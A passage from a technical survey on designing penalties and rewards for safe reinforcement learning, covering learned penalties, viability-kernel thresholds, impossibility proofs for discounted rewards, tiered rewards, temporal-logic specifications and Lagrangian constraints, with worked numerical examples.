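Calculating D and C takes more knowledge of the environment than a designer usually has. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent sets its own penalty as it learns. The agent already estimates the value of each state it visits. It records the highest and lowest estimates and uses the difference as the penalty for any unsafe transition. The method works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm and adds no new settings to tune. The penalty also scales with the task rewards, so multiplying them all by 100 multiplies the penalty by 100.

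The earlier work tested this approach, with a penalty estimated from the learned values, in a grid with lava and in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the lava grid, the agent took the short or long route depending on how often its moves went wrong. The researchers changed the Safety Gym tasks so that an episode ends when the robot reaches an unsafe state. They added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard training algorithm, and compared this version with plain TRPO and with two methods that limit the expected number of violations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that earlier studies often set this limit at 25, which allows many accidents.

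With the limit at zero, the other methods earned high returns but still collided often. The agent with the learned penalty collided much less but earned lower returns, partly because the task reward is given for moving towards the goal. Each method had only three training runs, each with a different random seed, which is few when results can vary widely between runs. The 2026 paper also reports that agents learned safe policies in high-dimensional continuous control.

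However, setting the penalty to the value gap does not guarantee the safest policy. In the shortcut example with a goal reward of 1, the values range from 0.2 in the first cell of the long way to 1 in the last. This gives a penalty of 0.8, but the robot would choose the long way only with a penalty above 8. At 0.8, the shortcut is worth 0.82 and the long way 0.1, so the robot keeps taking the shortcut and has an accident one time in ten. Under this rule, it would choose the long way only if the shortcut's accident risk were about one half or more.

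The gap estimates how much the agent can gain by taking risks, which is the D(R_max − R_min) part of the bound, but omits the division by C. It should therefore work best where a careless action, such as driving straight at an obstacle, is very likely to cause disaster, and worst where the risks are small and the possible gain from taking them is large.

### When every large penalty works

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a stronger result for deterministic environments. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A car moving too fast to stop before a wall is already outside the kernel, even though it has not crashed yet. The paper assumes that once the agent leaves the kernel, failure follows within a fixed number of steps, T. Any penalty above some finite threshold then gives an optimal policy that never fails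 when failure is avoidable, and that earns as much reward as any such policy can.

Larger penalties don't alter this policy, because an agent that never fails never pays them. For discrete time steps, a sufficient threshold is

p* = [R_U(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min]/γ^T.

R_U is the highest reward available in any doomed state. R_out is the highest reward for a move that ends outside the kernel, and R_in is the lowest for a move that ends inside it. V_min is the lowest value of any safe state when the agent must stay safe. The bracketed terms compare the most the agent could earn on its way to failure with the least it could earn by staying safe. Dividing by γ^T offsets discounting, which shrinks the penalty because it can arrive up to T steps after the fatal mistake.

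A delay before failure can make the threshold very large. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_min is 0 and γ is 0.9, the formula gives a threshold of 2.1 when failure is immediate, 23 when it can take 10 steps and about 2,150 when it can take 50. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalizing the earliest sign of inevitable failure. In their example, a robot drives off a shelf and breaks when it hits the ground. If the designer applies the penalty as the robot leaves the shelf, discounting doesn't weaken the penalty during the fall.

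Raising the discount factor also gives more weight to a delayed penalty, so a smaller one can be enough. But if staying safe continually reduces the agent's reward, a higher discount factor gives more weight to those losses too, and past some point the required penalty can rise again.

The threshold also depends on how the designer rewards the task. Massiani and colleagues modelled a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with γ at 0.6. When they rewarded only the target state, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the target height at any speed, it could collect rewards while moving too fast to avoid failure, and the required penalty was 111. A third reward function deducted reward for high speed and thruster use, which made some safe states very unattractive and raised the required penalty to 136. Both of these penalties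 were about a hundred times as large as a typical reward.

Recent work on learned driving uses a similar argument. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) assumes that a violation becomes inevitable at most H steps after the car enters an unsafe course, and derives a penalty that makes any such course worth less than a safe one. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) derives a similar threshold for agents that learn from recorded data. With either method, an engineer has to guess the time to failure instead of the penalty, and may be able to estimate that time from, for example, braking distances.

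### When accidents cannot be ruled out

Massiani and colleagues prove their theorem only for deterministic environments, but they expect it to extend to random ones if the agent can stay safe whatever disturbances occur. Gao's grid meets this condition because the robot can always avoid the hazard by pushing against walls. Every hazard penalty above 2.6 therefore gives the same policy.

The two-action example does not meet this condition because both routes carry some chance of reaching a bad state. Every policy therefore risks the penalty, and changing the penalty's size can keep changing which policy is best. In such environments, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm task performance, and they suggest setting a limit on the risk instead.

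A single penalty often cannot produce a chosen level of risk either. In an example from *Safe Value Functions*, the agent can wait for nothing or take a risky action that pays 1 and then leads to failure. The agent takes the risky action with probability θ. With γ at 0.1, its discounted risk is 0.1θ and its return is 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p), where p is now the penalty. If the designer allows a risk of 0.01, the best policy takes the risky action 10 per cent of the time. But when the penalty is below 10 the agent always takes it, and when the penalty is above 10 it never does. At exactly 10 every value of θ gives the same return, so the agent has no reason to settle on 10 per cent. (This value of 10 is the problem's Lagrange multiplier, the price that constrained methods search for.)

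Unavoidable risk also sets an upper limit on the penalty when the agent can refuse the task. Suppose the long way round in the earlier example has a risk of 0.01, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the robot can end the episode at once with a reward of 0. If each step before the goal gives a reward of −0.05, the shortcut is worth 0.9 − 0.1P and the long way is worth 0.54 − 0.01P. The robot takes the long way when the penalty is between 4 and 54. It takes the shortcut if the penalty is smaller and quits if it is larger.

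If the reward for each step is −0.1 instead, the long way is worth 0.09 − 0.01P. The robot then takes the shortcut when the penalty is below 9 and quits when it is above 9. No penalty makes the long way the single best choice, even though only the long way would satisfy a designer who wants the job done carefully.

*ROSARL* still defines a robot that quits as safe, because it has minimised its chance of disaster. The Minmax penalty formula prevents this outcome only if the robot cannot quit or if quitting itself counts as a disaster.

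### The cost of too large a penalty

Massiani and colleagues advise choosing the smallest sufficient penalty, because very large ones can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve. In theory, a designer whose environment meets their conditions could choose a penalty of a million, but a neural network that has to represent both that penalty and differences of 0.02 between ordinary actions may estimate those differences badly. Their theorem also assumes exact values, and they leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a network approximates those values.

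A penalty that suits a trained agent can stop an untrained one from learning. With a step cost of 0.05 and a penalty of 10, a robot that has an accident on one attempt in a hundred averages a total reward of 0.44 per attempt when it takes the long way. A beginner that has an accident on half its attempts, always at the last step, averages 0.5 − 0.45 − 5 = −4.95. Quitting earns 0, so any penalty above 0.1 makes quitting the better choice for this beginner, and it may learn to quit before it has practised enough to become safe.

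Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents with a range of penalties in a small environment called a chain walk, and measured how often the resulting policies failed and how many time steps they took to learn. Penalties that were too small could leave the agent unsafe, and ones that were too large could lengthen training.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found a narrow workable range in a control task. The paper tested its standard agent with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for violating a constraint. The return was highest at 0.1, and training did not converge with penalties above 1. Larger penalties also made the control inputs smoother, so the best setting depended partly on how much the designer valued smooth control. These tests used a safety filter, which overrides unsafe actions, so they don't show how many accidents the penalty alone would have prevented.

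A safety filter can also replace the penalty. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent trained behind a perfect filter can earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The proof requires that a set of safe states exists, that training starts inside it, and that the filter blocks every action that could lead out of it and no others. It therefore doesn't cover environments where accidents cannot be ruled out.

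Oh and colleagues compared two filters with two unfiltered methods on a simulated car in two tasks, with five training runs for each method. One filter simulated the car's next moves and checked that it could still stop. It allowed no violations during training in either task, and the agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. The other filter used a learned estimate of which states were safe and allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. One unfiltered method had no explicit penalty but ended the episode at each violation, so the agent received no further rewards from that episode. Its violations became rarer as training went on, but by then it had already accumulated the most of any method in one task and the second most in the other.

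## Proofs that no fixed rule suits every environment

A designer who knows the environment can often calculate rewards that produce the right behaviour, but one who has to fix the rewards before knowing the transition probabilities may have no correct choice, even for a very simple task. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved this for the task of eventually reaching a goal.

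Alur and colleagues consider a designer who knows the states, the actions, the starting state and which states count as the goal, and who then fixes a reward function and a discount factor below 1. The true objective is the probability of reaching the goal, however long it takes. They describe a four-state environment in which every choice of reward function and discount factor fails for some transition probabilities, because a policy with the highest return does not have the highest probability of reaching the goal.

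### A quick action and a slow one

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. The quick action reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent permanently stuck. If the agent takes the slow action, it waits and has probability q of reaching the goal at each step. As long as q is above zero, the slow action is certain to succeed eventually, so it is always the right choice.

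The designer sets a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99. The quick action is then worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The slow action is worth

γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)),

which is 0.908 at q = 0.1 and 0.832 at q = 0.05. The agent therefore chooses correctly in the first case and wrongly in the second. The switching point is at q = 0.083, an average wait of about 12 steps.

Raising the discount factor helps with longer waits. The agent chooses correctly at q = 0.05 if γ is above 0.9942, and at q = 0.001 if γ is above 0.99989. But no discount factor below 1 is high enough for every q.

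The designer could also add a penalty k for ending up in the dead end, which lowers the value of the quick action to 0.99 × (0.9 − 0.1k). At q = 0.05, any penalty above 0.60 makes the agent wait. But the penalty has to be fixed in advance, and the quick action still has a positive value whenever its chance of success is above k/(1 + k). The value of the slow action falls towards zero as q shrinks, so for every k there is a success chance and a small enough q at which the agent makes the wrong choice.

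| Failure penalty k | Success chance above which the quick action has positive value | Example of such a chance | Average wait beyond which the agent wrongly takes the quick action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 12.1 steps |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 26.0 steps |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.99 | 13.4 steps |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 12.2 steps |

In the last two rows, the penalty is ten times larger each time but failures are also ten times rarer, so the expected penalty stays at 0.1.

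### The proof for every discounted reward

Alur and colleagues' proof covers every reward function with bounded values, including ones that depend on everything the agent has done so far. Their environment has the same four states as the example: the start, the goal, a waiting state and a dead end. Runs never end, so rescaling and shifting the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 does not change which policies are optimal. They assume that some reward function is correct for all transition probabilities and derive a contradiction.

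1. Suppose first that the quick action never fails and that waiting never ends. Only the quick action reaches the goal, so a correct reward function must give it a higher return. Call the difference ε.
2. Choose a number of steps t so large that all the rewards after step t add up to at most ε/2, even if every one of them is 1. Discounting makes this possible, because they total at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, t is 757.
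3. Now give the waiting agent a tiny chance of reaching the goal at each step, so small that it almost certainly waits through the first t steps. The slow action now succeeds with probability 1. Its return can rise by at most ε/2 from rewards after step t, plus ε/8 from the rare runs in which the agent stops waiting sooner.
4. Give the quick action a small chance of failure, so that its return drops by at most ε/4.
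5. The quick action started ε ahead and has lost at most 7ε/8 of that lead. It still has the higher return, but it now reaches the goal with a probability below 1, while the slow action reaches it with probability 1.

The reward function that was correct in step 1 is therefore wrong in step 5. Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof works for safety tasks, in which the agent must never enter a bad state.

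### What the theorem assumes

The theorem supports the claim that no rule works in all environments. It does not show that a search in one environment must fail, because the designer in the proof chooses a reward before knowing the transition probabilities. For any one set of probabilities, a suitable reward may be easy to find. Alur and colleagues describe earlier methods that turn much more complicated tasks into correct rewards if a parameter such as the discount factor is high enough. The required value depends on the transition probabilities.

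The theorem also requires a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, in every environment, a reward of 1 on first reaching the goal makes the expected return equal to the probability of reaching it. Averaging rewards over an endless run also works for this task, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) extends this approach to a much wider class of tasks.

The limit on reward size also matters. If the agent received 1/γᵗ for first reaching the goal at step t, the reward would exactly cancel the discounting. With γ at 0.99, the reward for arriving at step 1,000 would be about 23,000, and it would grow without limit for later arrivals.

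The theorem counts a reward as wrong even if it lowers the chance of success by only one in a million. A designer might accept that loss, but it can be much larger. In the example, if the wait is long enough, the agent takes the quick action whenever that action's chance of success is above k/(1 + k), which can lower the overall chance of success by almost 1/(1 + k). A penalty of 100 keeps this loss below 1 per cent. But if waiting never leads to the goal, the quick action is the only way to succeed, and with the same penalty the agent does not take it even when it would work 98 per cent of the time.

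With a penalty of 1, the loss can approach one half in either case, and any other penalty makes one of the two losses larger. The same calculation applies to every bounded discounted reward in this environment, because only the returns for succeeding, failing and waiting forever matter. So no fixed reward can guarantee a success probability within, say, 0.4 of the best. A guarantee that holds in all environments must be weaker, like the one for the tiered rule of Zhou and colleagues.

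### Rare failures and the limits of learning

Alur and colleagues proved that designers also face a limit if they avoid choosing rewards by giving the task itself to a learning algorithm. They considered algorithms that output a new policy after every step. Such an algorithm is called PAC-MDP if, with a chosen level of confidence, at most N of its policies fall short of the best by more than a chosen tolerance. N may depend on the number of states and actions, the length of the task description, the tolerance and the confidence level, but not on the transition probabilities. Efficient PAC-MDP algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but none exists for the whole class of tasks that require reaching a goal or staying safe forever.

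The proof for safety uses an agent that can stay in its first state or move permanently to a second. In one version of the environment, the first state is safe and the second has a small chance δ of failure at each step. In the other version, the first state has the risk instead. Over an endless run, even a small risk at each step eventually leads to failure, so a policy that is close to the best in one version is bad in the other.

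Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to produce at most 1,000 bad policies with 90 per cent confidence, and it runs for 2,001 steps with δ at one in 20,000. In either version, there is a better than 90 per cent chance that no failure occurs, and the algorithm then has no data to distinguish the versions. Each of its 2,001 policies is bad in at least one version, so at least one version gets more than 1,000 bad policies, and the guarantee fails there. Allowing more bad policies doesn't help, because the same argument works with a smaller δ.

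Discounting avoids this problem because it gives little weight to events that are likely to happen late. With γ at 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for failure, a risk of one in 20,000 per step lowers the expected return by only about 0.005. The two states are then nearly equal in value, and the algorithm does not need to identify the safe one.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) makes such tasks learnable by discounting the task itself. Staying safe for k steps before a failure scores 1 − λᵏ, where λ is a number below 1. With λ at 0.99, a failure after 500 steps still scores 0.993. Discounting restores the guarantee, but it changes the objective for a designer who wants the agent never to fail.

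Other exceptions require more information or a deadline. The 2021 paper lists algorithms with guarantees that hold if the designer knows the smallest non-zero transition probability or which transitions are possible. It also reports a result by Yang, Littman and Carbin about tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always" and "eventually". For these tasks, the guarantee is possible exactly when a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether the agent has succeeded.

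These limits are relevant to the claim that no efficient search for rewards exists within one environment. They apply however the designer chooses the rewards, because the difficulty comes from the true objective. If a designer tunes a penalty and then tests the policy for 2,000 steps, a failure risk of one in 20,000 per step will usually produce no failures. No fixed number of test steps is enough for every possible risk, but a designer who cares only about risks above a known size can calculate how many are needed.

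### Tasks that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable reward, even when the designer knows the environment fully. They allowed rewards that depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier events. The designer can define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and each kind includes tasks that no such reward can express. To express a set of acceptable policies, a reward must give them all the same return from the start, and every other policy a lower one.

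Their main example has two states and two actions. The designer accepts the two policies that take a different action in each state, and rejects the two that take the same action in both. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ those in the second. Over one visit to each state, the returns are:

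| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1, then action 2 | Yes | x₁ + γy₂ |
| Action 2, then action 1 | Yes | x₂ + γy₁ |
| Action 1 both times | No | x₁ + γy₁ |
| Action 2 both times | No | x₂ + γy₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of the four rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Repeating the cycle does not change this, because it multiplies every return by the same factor. Abel and colleagues note that the impossibility holds for every choice of transition probabilities and discount factor. The same problem arises if a designer wants a robot on a grid to pick any one direction and always move that way.

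Such tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested whether a reward could express each set. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

This limit may matter less to a designer who needs only one acceptable policy. The designer can choose either of the two in the example and make it the best policy by deducting 1 for every action that departs from it. If both must remain acceptable, the state can record the agent's first action, and the reward can then depend on whether the second action matches it. The result shows that some objectives cannot be written as rewards of the usual kind. The proof starts from a complete description of the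 objective, so it does not support the claim that the true objective is missing.

### Finding a reward in a known environment

Abel and colleagues also gave a procedure that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists, and reports when none does. It runs in polynomial time, which means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

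1. List the fringe, which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. For each acceptable policy and each fringe policy, calculate the expected discounted visits to each state, which make the return linear in the unknown rewards.
3. Use a linear program to find rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and put them above every fringe policy by the largest possible margin.
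4. If the margin is positive, the rewards express the task. If it is zero, no reward does.

Only the fringe policies need to be compared with the acceptable ones. Any unacceptable policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing one action at a time without lowering the return. This path must pass through the fringe to reach the acceptable set, so the unacceptable policy is no better than some fringe policy. In Gao's grid, a single acceptable policy has at most 27 fringe policies, out of 262,144 deterministic policies in total.

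Abel and colleagues tested the procedure in a version of this grid where moves slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time. They counted two policies as acceptable, both very cautious near the hazard. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly found one of them with the computed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual rewards of +1 and −1. The procedure, like Sowerby and colleagues' linear program, counts against the claim that no efficient search exists for a single environment. However, both methods require a designer who already knows the environment and the acceptable policies.

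The problem is also easier when rewards can be any number. Abel and colleagues proved that if rewards can only be 0 or 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether any choice of them satisfies a given list of rankings between policies. A designer who considers only a few round numbers may therefore have a harder problem than one who uses a linear program to find rewards of any value.

The procedure can also handle several known environments at once by combining their inequalities into one linear program. But there may be no single reward that works in all of them, even if each environment has a suitable one. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments that share the same two states, A and B. The designer wants the agent to take action 1 in A and action 2 in B. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and action 2 moves it to the other, so the agent should stay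 in A and leave B. In the second, the effects are reversed, so it should leave A and stay in B. A reward that depends only on the state would have to make A better than B in the first environment and worse in the second.

This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state, although Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for other rewards. Deducting 1 for each wrong action works in both environments in this example, and in every other environment where the designer can name the right action in advance. It cannot help with the task of reaching a goal, because the right action in that task depends on the unknown probabilities.

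### The cheapest change that rules out bad actions

Some designers start with an existing reward and want to change it as little as possible. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in a fully known environment. The original reward function R̄ assigns a number to each action in each state. The designer declares which actions are admissible in each state, and a policy is admissible if it takes only admissible actions in the states it visits.

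The designer has to choose a new reward function R so that every deterministic policy within a margin ε of the best under R is admissible. Among the reward functions that achieve this, the designer looks for the one that minimises

‖R̄ − R‖₂ − λρ.

The first term is the size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual rewards. The second term is for performance, ρ, weighted by λ, where ρ is the expected return under the original rewards multiplied by 1 − γ. If several policies are within the margin, the designer assumes the agent will adopt the one with the lowest ρ.

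Banihashem and colleagues proved that even approximating the solution is NP-hard, including when λ is zero and only the size of the change matters. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems in which a change of size ξ is enough from problems that need a change larger than

ξ × √((|S| × |A|)^(1 − p)),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and p at 0.1, this factor is about 15. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a change within this factor of the smallest one for problems of every size.

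The difficulty comes from the number of admissible policies. With two admissible actions in each of 20 states, there can be more than a million policies, and each may require a different change to the rewards. If the designer has chosen one target policy, the full version of *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* gives an efficient way to find an approximately minimal change. The general problem is also easy when actions do not affect which state comes next, because the designer can treat each state separately.

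This is the only one of these results that shows a search for rewards to be computationally hard in a single, fully known environment with unrestricted reward values. But the hard problem is finding the cheapest change to the rewards. A designer who only wants to rule out inadmissible actions has a much easier problem, because a large enough penalty on each of them is sufficient as long as an admissible policy exists. The hardness result matters when changes are costly, for example when the designer has to pay another party to change its behaviour.

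Banihashem and colleagues also developed a local search that starts from the best admissible policy and looks for others that require smaller changes to the rewards. In one test, the agent earned extra reward for walking on grass that the designer wanted to protect. Steering the agent around the grass to its original goal gave an objective value of 9.46, where lower is better. The search reached 7.92 by sending the agent to a different goal, which earned less under the original rewards but required a smaller change to them.

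## Specifying tasks with tiers, logic or constraints

Designers can avoid some tuning by specifying the task differently. They can sort states into tiers and follow a rule for how far apart the rewards must be, write the task as a logical formula, or set a limit on harm and let the training algorithm find the matching penalty. They still have to choose some numbers with each approach.

### Rewards in tiers

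No fixed discounted reward leads an agent to the policy with the highest probability of reaching a goal in every environment. Zhou and colleagues' Tiered Reward rule works in every environment because it has a weaker guarantee, which is only that no other policy is clearly better than the agent's.

Every state is a goal, an obstacle or background, and a run ends when the agent enters a goal or an obstacle. One policy dominates another if, for every number of steps t, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal by step t and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and the two policies differ for at least one t. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. The three-tier rule is

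obstacle reward < background reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward.

The middle term, W, is the return from wandering in background states forever. The rule therefore makes the goal better than endless wandering and the obstacle worse. An agent that reaches the goal after t steps has collected W(1 − γ^t) on the way, so its return is

W + γ^t × (goal reward − W).

Under the rule the bracket is positive, so reaching the goal sooner always raises the return. The same formula holds for an obstacle, but its bracket is negative, so hitting the obstacle later raises the return. A policy that dominated the agent's would therefore have a higher return, which is impossible if the agent's policy already has the highest return. The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities.

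Zhou and colleagues give three plausible sets of rewards for the grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, with γ at 0.9:

| Obstacle, background, goal | Wandering forever | Meets the rule? | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, +0.5 | 0 | Yes | Pareto-optimal |
| −1, −0.1, +1 | −1 | No, the obstacle ties with wandering | Pareto-optimal |
| −1, −0.9, 0 | −9 | No, the obstacle is better than wandering | Dominated |

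The second row shows that the rule is sufficient but not necessary. In the third, the agent loses so much by staying in the grid that it has little reason to avoid the hazard.

All three sets rank the obstacle below the background and the background below the goal, as most designers would. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets with this ranking, and 90.5 per cent of them produced dominated policies. The rule allows far fewer sets than the ranking does. If all the rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the background reward must be between −0.1 and 0.1. If the three rewards are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and sorted, only about 8 per cent of sets meet the rule.

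Whether rewards meet the rule also depends on the discount factor. The grid's usual rewards of +1, −1 and −0.04 meet it when γ is 0.9, because wandering forever is then worth −0.4. When γ is 0.96 or higher, wandering forever is worth −1 or less, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### What the tiers leave open

The rule does not determine how much risk the agent should take to save time. The robot from the earlier example can again take a one-step shortcut, with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, or a safe route of ten steps. Neither policy dominates, because the shortcut is faster and the other route is safer. With γ at 0.9, a background reward of 0, a goal reward of 1 and an obstacle reward of −k, the shortcut is worth 0.81 − 0.09k and the safe route 0.35. The robot takes the shortcut when k is below about 5.1 and the safe route when k is higher. Obstacle rewards of −1 and −10 both meet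 the rule, so the designer still has to choose between them.

The same gap is why the rule does not contradict the impossibility theorem. In the example with a quick action that works 90 per cent of the time and a slow one that always works eventually, both actions are Pareto-optimal, so a tiered reward may lead the agent to choose either.

The designer also has to sort the states into tiers. Hitting an obstacle must end the run, so the three-tier rule does not apply to a robot that bumps a table and carries on.

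For tasks with subgoals, Zhou and colleagues extend the rule to any number of tiers. All rewards are zero or negative, and each tier's reward must be less than 1/(1 − γ) times the reward of the tier above. They argue that the agent then behaves like a ratchet, treating higher tiers as goals and lower tiers as obstacles.

This method produces rewards of very large magnitude. With γ at 0.99, each further tier multiplies the magnitude by about 100. One set of five tiers has rewards of 0, −5, −505, −50,505 and −5,050,505, and with nine tiers the lowest reward is about −5 × 10¹⁴. Training methods that use neural networks often rescale rewards to a small range. Rescaling the five rewards to between −1 and 0 gives the second-best tier about −0.000001, which a network can hardly distinguish from the goal's reward of 0.

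Zhou and colleagues therefore lowered γ to 0.5 in their neural-network tests, which reduced the five rewards to 0, −5, −15, −35 and −75. But at that γ, a reward ten steps away counts for only about a thousandth of its size. A designer with many tiers has to balance keeping the rewards manageable against having the agent look far ahead.

### Tasks as formulas

A designer can specify a task in linear temporal logic without choosing reward sizes, by labelling the states and combining the labels with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, "avoid b until g" holds for a run if the agent reaches a state labelled g without first entering one labelled b. The agent maximizes the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

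This solves the earlier problem of the two routes to a goal. Only the second route can satisfy the formula, so the agent prefers it however likely it is to get stuck, short of certainty. (The text by Littman and colleagues names the first action at this point, but their own analysis implies the second.)

To train an agent on a formula, Littman and colleagues combine the environment with a small second MDP that tracks progress:

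1. The formula starts as undecided.
2. If the agent enters a state labelled g, the formula is satisfied, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the run ends.
3. If the agent enters a state labelled b first, the formula has failed and the run ends with no reward.
4. After any other move the formula remains undecided, except that it expires with a small probability μ, which counts as failure.

The expected return is then the probability of satisfying the formula before it expires. Littman and colleagues call the logic of formulas with expiry geometric linear temporal logic. They added expiry because some plain formulas, such as "always stay safe", cannot be learned in any fixed number of steps. With expiry, "always" means until a random deadline, and a tiny risk of failure only slightly lowers the probability of success.

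The expiry parameter μ reintroduces discounting. A formula is still undecided after k uneventful steps with probability (1 − μ)^k, so μ = 0.01 has the same effect as γ = 0.99. The agent therefore still chooses the quick action in the earlier example, which works 90 per cent of the time, over the slow one, which has a 0.05 chance of working at each step, unless μ is below about 0.0058.

The designer no longer needs a penalty but must still choose μ to suit the waiting times in the environment. At least μ is easy to interpret, because the average deadline is 1/μ steps.

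Formulas can also describe sequences that are awkward to write as rewards. Littman and colleagues use a grid in which the agent should reach a red cell without touching blue, and then go to a green cell. If red and green both carried a positive reward, the agent could reasonably stop at either. The formula requires both in order, but the memory this needs expands the problem from 25 cells to 98 states.

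In one version of the grid, a blue wall separates red from green. The agent goes around the wall to reach red and then straight through it to reach green. This satisfies the formula, which prohibits blue only until the agent has reached red. A designer who wanted the agent to avoid blue throughout would need a different formula, because no change to μ would fix the problem.

### Averages in place of discounting

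Other researchers keep the plain formulas and change how the rewards are added up. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0 at each step before it reaches the goal and 1 at each step after, and the objective is its average reward over an endless run. An agent that arrives after 1,000 steps has averaged 0.9 by step 10,000 and 0.999 by step one million. Its long-run average is 1 however late it arrives, and an agent that never arrives averages 0. The expected long-run average therefore equals the probability of reaching the goal.

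The impossibility proof for discounted rewards relied on a step t after which the remaining rewards were too small to matter. A long-run average has no such step, because no finite stretch at the beginning affects it. For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to hurry, since reaching the goal in ten steps is as good as reaching it in ten million.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* extends this idea to every task that linear temporal logic can express. It first shows that the reward needs memory. For example, a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once, and it can either stay on the road or drive to the station and come back. A car that never visits and a car that visits once both spend almost all of an endless run staying on the road, so they have the same average reward under any reward function without memory. The designer needs a reward machine, which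 is a reward function with a small memory. Here the memory records whether the car has visited the station never, once or more than once, and the car receives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

For other formulas, the machine tracks progress and identifies groups of states in which the agent could stay forever and satisfy the task. The paper fixes one action for each state in such a group, chosen so that repeating these actions satisfies the task, and rewards the agent only while it follows them. If the agent were rewarded just for being in the group, it might stay there but stop visiting a state that the task requires it to visit again and again.

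These groups depend on which moves are possible. If the designer knows the possible moves, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton that represents the formula. If not, the machine must store every move the agent has made and revise the groups as new moves appear, which makes its size exponential. In both cases the rewards are only 0 and 1, and the designer does not need to know any probabilities. A policy whose average reward is within ε of the best also satisfies the formula with a probability within ε of the best.

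The translation removes the need to choose reward sizes, but it doesn't make the task easier to learn. The paper's algorithm solves a series of discounted problems, setting γ to 1 − 1/k in round k and requiring more accuracy each time. With probability 1, every policy from some round onwards is optimal, but nobody can predict which round. No algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for all these tasks within a fixed time.

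Many methods instead translate formulas into discounted rewards to use ordinary training algorithms. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) point out in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* that the guarantees of these methods depend on parameters that the designer must choose from knowledge or assumptions about the environment. Earlier proofs often showed only that suitable values exist, or gave bounds so strict that learning might be inefficient. Shao and Kwiatkowska derive better bounds and compare settings directly with a model checker, a program that calculates the probability that a policy satisfies a formula. This makes the tuning easier to check but does not eliminate it.

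### Limits and the price of breaking them

A designer who finds it hard to say how bad a collision is, relative to a late delivery, may find it easier to say how many collisions are tolerable. A constrained MDP has a reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for each collision. The agent has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return of policy π, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

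The usual method combines the two parts into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, cannot be negative. For a fixed λ, maximising L is the same as ordinary training with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost, because λd does not depend on the policy. The multiplier is therefore a penalty weight, and the algorithm adjusts it as follows:

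1. Train the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Measure the average cost of its runs and subtract the limit.
3. Add η times this difference to λ, where η is a step size, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.
4. Repeat.

While the agent exceeds the limit, the difference is positive and the penalty rises. The penalty falls when the agent stays below the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price for violating the constraint.

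Suppose a delivery robot works faster when it is less careful. A policy with an average of C collisions per day earns 5C − C²/4, which is highest at 10 collisions. With a penalty of λ per collision, the best policy has 10 − 2λ collisions, or none once λ reaches 5. The designer allows an average of four. Starting from no penalty, and letting the agent find its best policy before each update, the method gives:

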